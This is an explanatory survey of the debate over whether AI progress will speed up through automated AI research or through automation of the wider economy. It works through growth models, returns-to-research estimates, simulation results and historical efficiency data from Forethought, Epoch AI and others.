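# Will AI Progress Speed Up Through Automated AI Research or Through Automation of the Whole Economy?

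## What the dispute is about and who takes part in it

Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about what would make AI improve much faster than it does now. In the AI-research-first view, progress will speed up sharply once AI can do AI research, even while people still do most other work. The research group Forethought has set out this view most fully. In the broad-automation view, progress will speed up sharply only after AI has automated much of the economy, because only a much larger economy can pay for the chips, experiments and data that further progress needs. This view's best-known defenders worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and later founded the company Mechanize.

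Both sides give much the same account of how AI improves. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson attribute progress to two sources, computing power ("compute") and software. As an example of the first, GPT-3, a language model that could hold a conversation and write working code, was essentially GPT-2 with far more compute. Developers use training compute to build a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model, whether for customers or for researchers working on the next one. Software, in this debate, means everything that improves AI other than more hardware, including the design of the network, the training methods, the data, and the tools built around the finished model.

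Better software can substitute for extra chips, so Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures progress in effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If software becomes ten times as efficient in five years, one calculation at the end of that period achieves as much as ten did at the start. Much of the dispute is expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

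### Two feedback loops

In the software feedback loop, better AI does more AI research, and the research produces better AI. An engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to speed up the program that trains the company's next model. The assistant finds a saving, so the same chips train a stronger assistant, and that one finds the next saving sooner. Nobody has bought a chip. If rounds like this kept AI progress accelerating on fixed hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson concentrate on what happens after one milestone, the full automation of AI research: AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They call such a system ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. Today's systems fall short of that, although they already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues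 (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

In the economic feedback loop, better AI raises output or revenue, the money pays for more compute and data, and these produce better AI. For example, a ChatGPT subscriber helps pay for chips and also supplies data. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and the subscriber's reply can help train a later model. Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, gave this example in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

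This loop can be much smaller than the economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the same diagram describes either a country's output or the revenue of a single AI firm, and that the one-firm version is clearly operating already. In principle, a company could pay for many chips by selling only coding tools, while shops, hospitals and building sites changed little. So the fact that AI revenue buys compute gives little support by itself to the broad-automation view, which holds that the loop must include a large share of ordinary work before AI progress speeds up sharply.

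Feedback loops are also nothing new in technology. Engineers have long designed computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips, as Chan and colleagues note. What matters is how strongly each turn feeds the next. Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration when AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. (Once a model includes the economic loop, chips that AI's own earnings pay for count as part of the loop.)

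For the percentage rate of AI progress to keep rising, software that is twice as good has to produce new improvements more than twice as fast. This condition is demanding, and a savings account, for example, doesn't meet it. Doubling the balance only doubles the yearly interest, so the account keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Automation that falls short of the condition could still speed up AI progress a lot when AI first replaces people, but progress would then slow down again.

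### Four questions that the debate mixes

Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case for broad automation in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The title's claim is about where AI's economic value will come from. They argue that the economy pays far more for ordinary labour than for research, so AI that can do both will earn most of its revenue in ordinary jobs. They grant that AI used only for research would still be very valuable. Someone on the AI-research-first side can accept all of this, because research that improves AI may earn nothing for a year and still change what AI can do by the end of it.

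The two sides do disagree about what will speed up AI progress itself. Eth and Davidson think that once AI does all the software research, the AI workforce will probably grow faster than the easy discoveries run out. Erdil and Barnett answer that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. AI can speed up the supply of chips only by working throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in the industries that supply it. They therefore expect a software-driven speed-up to stall early until the physical economy catches up. Cunningham and colleagues consider a further possibility, in which AI quickly gets better at the kind of optimisation that improves AI software but only slowly gets better at the work most of the economy pays for.

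The dispute also concerns the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other jobs, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it promises a competitive edge, and AI companies hold unmatched data on their own ways of working. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two later stages, in which AI would take over the design of better chips and then the production of chips, which involves mines, transport and factories and so needs capable robots.

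Erdil and Barnett expect something closer to the reverse. They argue that most research jobs require long projects, coordination with colleagues, specialised equipment and often manual work, and that AI able to manage all of that could already do most other jobs. This argument is stronger for a medical laboratory than for a software team at an AI company. Continual learning, a system's ability to keep improving from experience after deployment, as an employee does on the job, is also in dispute. The more that ordinary work depends on it, the longer that work may take to automate after AI has mastered research tasks with quick, clear feedback.

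The last disagreement is about timing. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045, whereas Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Timing also affects the argument about mechanism. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil and Barnett, said in the same interview that if human-level AI did arrive in 2027, a software-only take-off would be quite likely, because software would have to have improved greatly on limited compute.

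Both sides accept that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all work. Erdil and Barnett say so explicitly, and in the last stage Forethought describes, robots build and run the chip factories.

### How the two camps formed

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could therefore design better machines, and Good wrote that an explosion of intelligence would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers have mostly questioned whether it would. Cunningham and colleagues point out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or that some part of the process may become a bottleneck.

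Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a little-known early literature by computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around the turn of the century, who wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer hardware. Economists came to the subject late. In the 2010s, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones re-examined Good's claim and showed that, in a simple model, whether it holds depends on a single number, the returns to scale in improving the machine.

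Davidson's 2023 report put both loops into one simulation, in which AI gradually takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Automating research increases the effective compute that a dollar buys, and automating the wider economy supplies more dollars. Davidson assumed that research tasks would be somewhat easier to automate than tasks elsewhere. Epoch AI's staff wrote the code, ran the simulations and put an adjustable version online, which they introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson thanked Erdil and Besiroglu, among others, for feedback.

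Erdil and Besiroglu thanked Davidson in turn in their own 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which examined whether AI could push the world economy's growth above 30 percent a year. The main argument that it could is that investment can add AI workers faster than human workers. The AI workers raise output, and the extra output pays for more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections, including regulation and scarce inputs, and judged it about as likely as not this century. Open Philanthropy, Davidson's employer, supported the work, so the later opponents began with some of the same funding as well as shared models.

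By 2025 they had drawn opposite conclusions. Eth and Davidson published on 26 March, and Erdil and Barnett's essay came out the same year. On 17 April Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize with a bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour and not from "geniuses in a data center". The company makes simulated workplaces where AI systems learn to do jobs, so its founders now have a financial interest in a view they had argued as researchers. Patel, their interviewer, is an investor. Fortune reported that Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022, met an angry reception, and that the head of a group campaigning for a pause in AI development called him a traitor.

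Epoch AI has no single view on the question. Erdil and Barnett's essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's newsletter of signed commentary, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Eth and Davidson base much of the opposing case on Epoch's own estimates of how fast AI software improves and how much research each improvement takes. Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates of the same kind, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced for Epoch.

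The main papers of 2026 have authors from many institutions. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the technological and economic loops in one growth model. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Cunningham's co-authors come from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from six universities, and one also works at Epoch. Chan and colleagues are closest to the AI-research-first view, and they include Davidson and Eth, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ord is warier of the equations that these papers share. He shows that growth can become infinite at a fixed date, as some of the models predict, only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

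### Three quantities

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the intelligence explosion has become "a question of parameters". Three of these parameters come up repeatedly.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If a laboratory hires 1 percent more researchers and its output of useful ideas rises by 0.5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, the laboratory needs four times as many researchers to produce twice as many ideas. Elasticities multiply along a feedback loop. Suppose that 1 percent better software makes a model 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. In one turn of the loop, 1 percent better software then speeds up research by 0.4 percent.

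The returns to research effort, or r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doing as much research again as everyone has done so far makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes software about 1.4 times as efficient.

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to explain why a fully automated software loop accelerates only if r is above 1. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen, and progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers and the third four and a half. The three doublings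 then take two months, one and a half months, and just over one month. Each doubling requires more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers required.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to chips and laboratories respond by using about 7 percent fewer researchers per chip, σ is roughly 0.7. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. In a standard production formula where researchers and chips start with equal weight, σ is 0.7 and the number of chips is fixed, ten times as many researchers produce about 2.4 times the research output, and a hundred times as many produce about 3.7 times. Adding more researchers can never raise output to much more than five times its starting level. If σ is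 1, there is no such limit, and a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the output.

In his conversation with Patel, Erdil used the comparison of an army with excellent leaders and only 100 soldiers. The figure of 0.7 that he and Barnett cite is for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They knew of no good estimate for researchers and experiments in AI.

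## Models of AI improving its own software on fixed hardware

Writing for Forethought, Eth and Davidson note that training a leading AI model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training a model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. At first, each copy may do much less work than a person. If an early system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But every gain in efficiency reduces the computation each copy needs, and Eth and Davidson think AI would soon supply far more research labour than people do.

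Eth and Davidson put the recent doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, and guessed that the extra labour might cut it to a month or two. The pace of later doublings depends on r. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which they compared, very roughly, with the yearly gain that the best systems now get from software, chips and spending together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, about 8 and about 5 days. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4 based on past data, and 0.5 to 2 once the supply of chips stops growing. They called an explosion "at least decently likely".

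### The equations

How fast would such an explosion be, and how far would it go? Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a small simulation to find out. They write S for the level of AI software, L for the cognitive labour that goes into improving it, and C for the compute available for experiments. Without the constants, the model is:

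R = L^α × C^(1−α)

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

L ∝ S

The first line combines labour and compute into a single research input, R. Compute, C, never changes, and α is the weight of labour. The second line gives the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero because improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The third line links software back to labour. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. Davidson and Houlden count software as twice as good when an improvement speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies would, whether it makes the copies cheaper, faster or cleverer.

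Their middle values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. When software doubles, labour doubles too. Research input rises by only 41 percent because labour has half the weight, and research speeds up by only 23 percent because of duplicated work. The next doubling is also harder. If β is 0.25, it is 19 percent harder, so it arrives slightly sooner than the last. If β is 0.43, it is 35 percent harder, so it arrives later.

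In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Doublings speed up only if λα is larger than β, which is the same as r, or λα/β, being above 1. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which is 0.3 at the middle values, and the factor becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)). So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p determines how strongly. In the earlier example with r at 0.7, Eth and Davidson ignored duplication among researchers, which amounts to setting p at 1, and each doubling took 35 percent longer than the one before. With p at 0.3, it takes only 9 percent longer.

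If r stayed above 1 forever, software quality would become infinite in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on how good software can get and lower r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

### The inputs

The simulation starts when AI takes over all the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems then replace each human researcher, and that each system is as able as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour therefore rises 900-fold while the chips stay the same.

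Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate how much faster software would improve. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they take this average to imply a tenfold speed-up in software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the combined figure was 28 times. The model's own formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these figures, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. The evidence is thin, since much of it comes from five people and the formula assumes that a shortage of chips doesn't block the extra labour.

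Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software and adjusted it up and down, sometimes by judgement. The simulation gives equal weight to equal ratios within the range, so about 58 percent of the weight lies above 1. Their probability of about 60 percent that progress will accelerate, at least at first, therefore comes directly from the range they chose.

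Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24. AI could therefore become four orders of magnitude more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do, and they widen this to between two and six. They then add four to ten more for improvements on human learning. For instance, the brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years. By the proportions that suit language models, that is far too little data for its size, and a learner given more data might match the brain with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may not follow those proportions at all.

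### A worked example

In the model, software doubles every three months before full automation. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so with chips fixed, three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. At the new pace, those doublings take nine months, even if the pace doesn't increase further.

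If r is 0.7 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 9 percent longer than the last. The 24th takes about three months, as long as a doubling took before automation, and all 24 together take about two and a half years. Even so, 15 of the doublings happen in the first year, which equals nearly two years of progress at the old overall rate. If r is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, and the 24 doublings take a little over six months.

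These calculations hold r constant, but a ceiling on software would make r fall, which matters a great deal when r starts at 1.2. Without a ceiling, software would become infinite after about eleven months. With one, r falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress stops accelerating. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, in the middle of the range, this happens after fewer than two orders of magnitude. By then the pace is at most about a third faster than it was just after the initial eightfold jump.

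On the median inputs, AI progress jumps to a much higher speed, accelerates mildly for a while and then gradually slows. Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast with that of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If "last" means that progress keeps accelerating, the median case is not far from Erdil and Barnett's view. The two forecasts differ more on the initial jump and on how long progress stays well above its old rate.

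### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress occurred within one year in about 60 percent of runs, and within four months in about 40 percent. At least ten years of progress occurred within one year in about 20 percent of runs, and within four months in about 10 percent.

About three years passed between GPT-2, whose output was mostly babble, and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. In the simulation, three years' worth of progress starts from systems that already match human researchers. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as now and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a radically new approach to AI. They call the model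 a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

Feedback has little effect on the one-year figures. At a steady pace, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one, and twenty times as fast to fit ten years into one. Given the range that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up, the chance of exceeding 6 is about 60 percent and the chance of exceeding 20 is about 17 percent. These results, which assume no feedback, are almost the same as the simulation's because the runs that accelerate roughly balance the runs that slow down. Feedback makes a clear difference over four months. A steady pace would fit three years of progress into that time in only about a fifth of runs, half as many as in the simulation.

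### Assumptions that carry the result

The simulation begins on the day of full automation but does not specify when that day is. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. In that version, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 percent. They attribute the rise to more favourable inputs. Because this version starts earlier, they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away.

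These models assume that people never delay progress to understand what the AI has built, check that it is safe or weigh the legal risk. Eth and Davidson suggested that governments might restrict AI research when progress felt too fast and relax the rules when it felt too slow, as they imposed and lifted lockdowns during COVID. Progress might then stay close to a steady exponential rate, which would otherwise require r to be exactly 1.

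The first equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so a fixed stock of chips never caps research. If the true elasticity is below 1, the loop will eventually hit a cap, however high r was at the start. Erdil and Barnett's main objection is to this assumption.

The ceiling on software improvements is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden call it "a massive remaining uncertainty" and say their figure involves a fair amount of guesswork. The ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress at the recent rate is about ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, and software can't supply that much if the ceiling is closer. Returns might fall steeply long before AI gets near the ceiling, perhaps because large improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until the last order of magnitude.

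### Training each new model from scratch

One objection to a software explosion is that a company can't use many software improvements until it has trained a new model, and training a leading model takes about three months. At 11 days per doubling, almost nine doublings would occur during a 100-day training run.

Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and short rounds of extra training, don't require a new model. A company can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, the company might finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

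Davidson put numbers on this reply in a Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of about 2.5. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which uses up one more doubling. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally larger in a more explosive loop. If one doubling would have been enough, the company now needs two.

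When Davidson and Houlden added this adjustment to their simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56 to 57 percent. The adjustment also works in reverse, which kept the chance from falling. When progress slows, companies can let training runs grow longer again and get more capable models.

The adjustment assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Davidson also considers the case in which full automation comes suddenly, while a run still lasts 100 days. The explosion then takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, for example 16 months instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Retraining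 could also delay the explosion much longer if companies can't speed up a run by spreading it over more chips.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that retraining would prevent an explosion, but it gives weaker support to the fastest scenarios. The simulated chance of three years of progress in four months stays at about 40 percent after the adjustment only because training in the simulation always speeds up in step with research.

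Data may cause a similar delay. AI companies now rely on human work to improve their training data. They refine text from the internet, pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and have AI systems practise by rebuilding software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow an explosion but argues that it wouldn't stop one, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can already produce better data than humans can.

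### When people still do part of the research

AI is unlikely to take over every research task at the same time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating while people still do some of the research.

The standard equations treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equations imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

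Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and distinguishes two ways AI improves. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI's share of the work eventually takes almost no compute, but people still have to do the rest, so the project moves at their speed. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

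Tadepalli estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates gives returns to research of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do. After subtracting the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate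 treats the lengths of 96 test tasks as a fair guide to real research, but a laboratory with many months-long projects would automate more slowly.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer finding. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Even if the estimate of 1.07 is exactly right, the acceleration would be slow. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent.

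The model strengthens the AI-research-first view because it shows that the acceleration can start before full automation. But Tadepalli doesn't answer Erdil and Barnett's argument, because the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and not the compute for their experiments. If AI can choose research directions better than any person could, the model includes this only as a gain in efficiency.

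### How long each round takes

In Davidson and Houlden's equations, software improves continuously, and the doubling time can keep shrinking as long as r stays above 1. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds. Ord uses "generation time", a term from population biology, for the time one round takes, from the work of one AI system to the improved system that results. The doubling time can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round improves the software more, but only shorter rounds can make growth reach infinity by a fixed date.

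Rounds of improvement vary widely in length. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding program in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. Ord thinks each kind of round has a minimum length, and that very short rounds would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

If rounds stop getting shorter at some point but each one still improves AI by the same percentage, growth speeds up while AI takes over from people, then settles at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally levels off. The median case in Davidson and Houlden's model has a similar shape, but there the acceleration ends because returns fall. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because a steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress each year.

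Ord also doubts how much any measurement of returns can show. Whether an explosion happens depends on the returns at every later level of AI, so a figure from a limited period can't confirm one or rule one out without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve, like the one Davidson and Houlden make when they lower r in equal steps. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. But the available measurements are rough, and small differences lead to very different outcomes near the threshold, where Davidson and Houlden's median and Tadepalli's estimate both lie. Ord would also like to know how returns are changing and how far companies can shorten each round, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

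## Historical data on how much research effort AI progress takes

To estimate r from historical data, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

The method follows from an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply both to software and to whole economies. They write A for efficiency, I for research effort and θ for a constant:

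(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

This is Davidson and Houlden's equation for software with different letters, rearranged so that the left side is a growth rate. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate for years, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of new improvements, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore r, which is λ/β here, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

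Cunningham and colleagues calculate r for language models. They assume that efficiency triples each year, so that a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. Research staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort still triples, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. If efficiency doubles instead, r is about 0.63.

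### Chess engines and other software

Dividing growth rates gives a reliable estimate of r only when both rates have been steady. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4, far above the threshold. But when they fitted the full equation to 255 observations, allowing for sudden jumps such as the program's adoption of a neural network in 2020, they estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is probably just below the threshold.

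For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. They measured effort by counting research-paper authors, and combined the data with a deliberately vague starting assumption that r had a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
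| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, are the only case whose interval lies entirely above 1, but they also have the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, which doubled in efficiency about every two years.

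Erdil and colleagues also asked whether research effort explains progress at all. In US data from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the economy's productivity rose almost in parallel. The series contains 66 yearly observations, but they are only about as useful as three for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had made no difference to productivity. Data on AI probably have the same weakness, since efficiency, staff and chips have all grown exponentially at the same time.

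Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for Epoch cover three subfields of AI and again use author counts. Chan and colleagues report that the central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, and that two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. The averages across the subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. From these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back.

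That figure depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden instead assumed that researchers duplicate one another's work and that labour is only half of what research needs. With their middle values and the same r of about 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 6 percent less time than the last, instead of 24 percent less, and the tenfold speed-up takes around six years. It is hard to tell from historical data which assumption is right. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.

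### How fast AI software improves

The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the estimates for language models. A 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and others had estimated growth of about threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. Central estimates from later studies range from threefold to twentyfold. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. If research effort triples each year, r could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 within that range.

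Researchers have two ways to estimate how fast training efficiency grows. Some look for newer models that reach the same benchmark score with less training compute, and others fit a statistical model to compute, scores and release dates. Both groups have little data, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a single pair of models can distort an estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow more than 200 million-fold in a year.

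The statistical models need strong assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, which Ho concedes is false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates largely miss post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into an assistant or a system that reasons at length. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests.

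Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures, all of which imply that compute requirements halve every six to eight months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model. The third is for the compute needed to run one, which has fallen mostly through distillation, where developers use a large model's output to train a small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute.

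This matters for r because, in a software loop, models that need less compute to run let a company deploy more AI researchers on the same chips, while more efficient training gives it more capable ones. Distillation reduces the compute needed to run a model but can't, by itself, produce a system better than the large model it started from. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI are based on training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether returns are similar for inference efficiency.

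### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced the measured gains. The 2024 estimate of threefold growth implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, replacing modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The tested changes included the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together, all the tested changes made the models 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would have predicted.

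Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extended this trend to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain in efficiency of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the Transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. For very small training runs, the gain over the whole period was only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

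The measured growth rate therefore depends on which old model is the baseline. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its Transformers once and afterwards only trains larger ones. Its efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, which means zero growth against that baseline. If the company also tripled its research staff every year, r would be 0.44 with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the ordinary Transformer.

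If much of the historical record looks like this, efficiency gains would slow when compute stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers were working. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and the company has to buy more chips to go beyond it.

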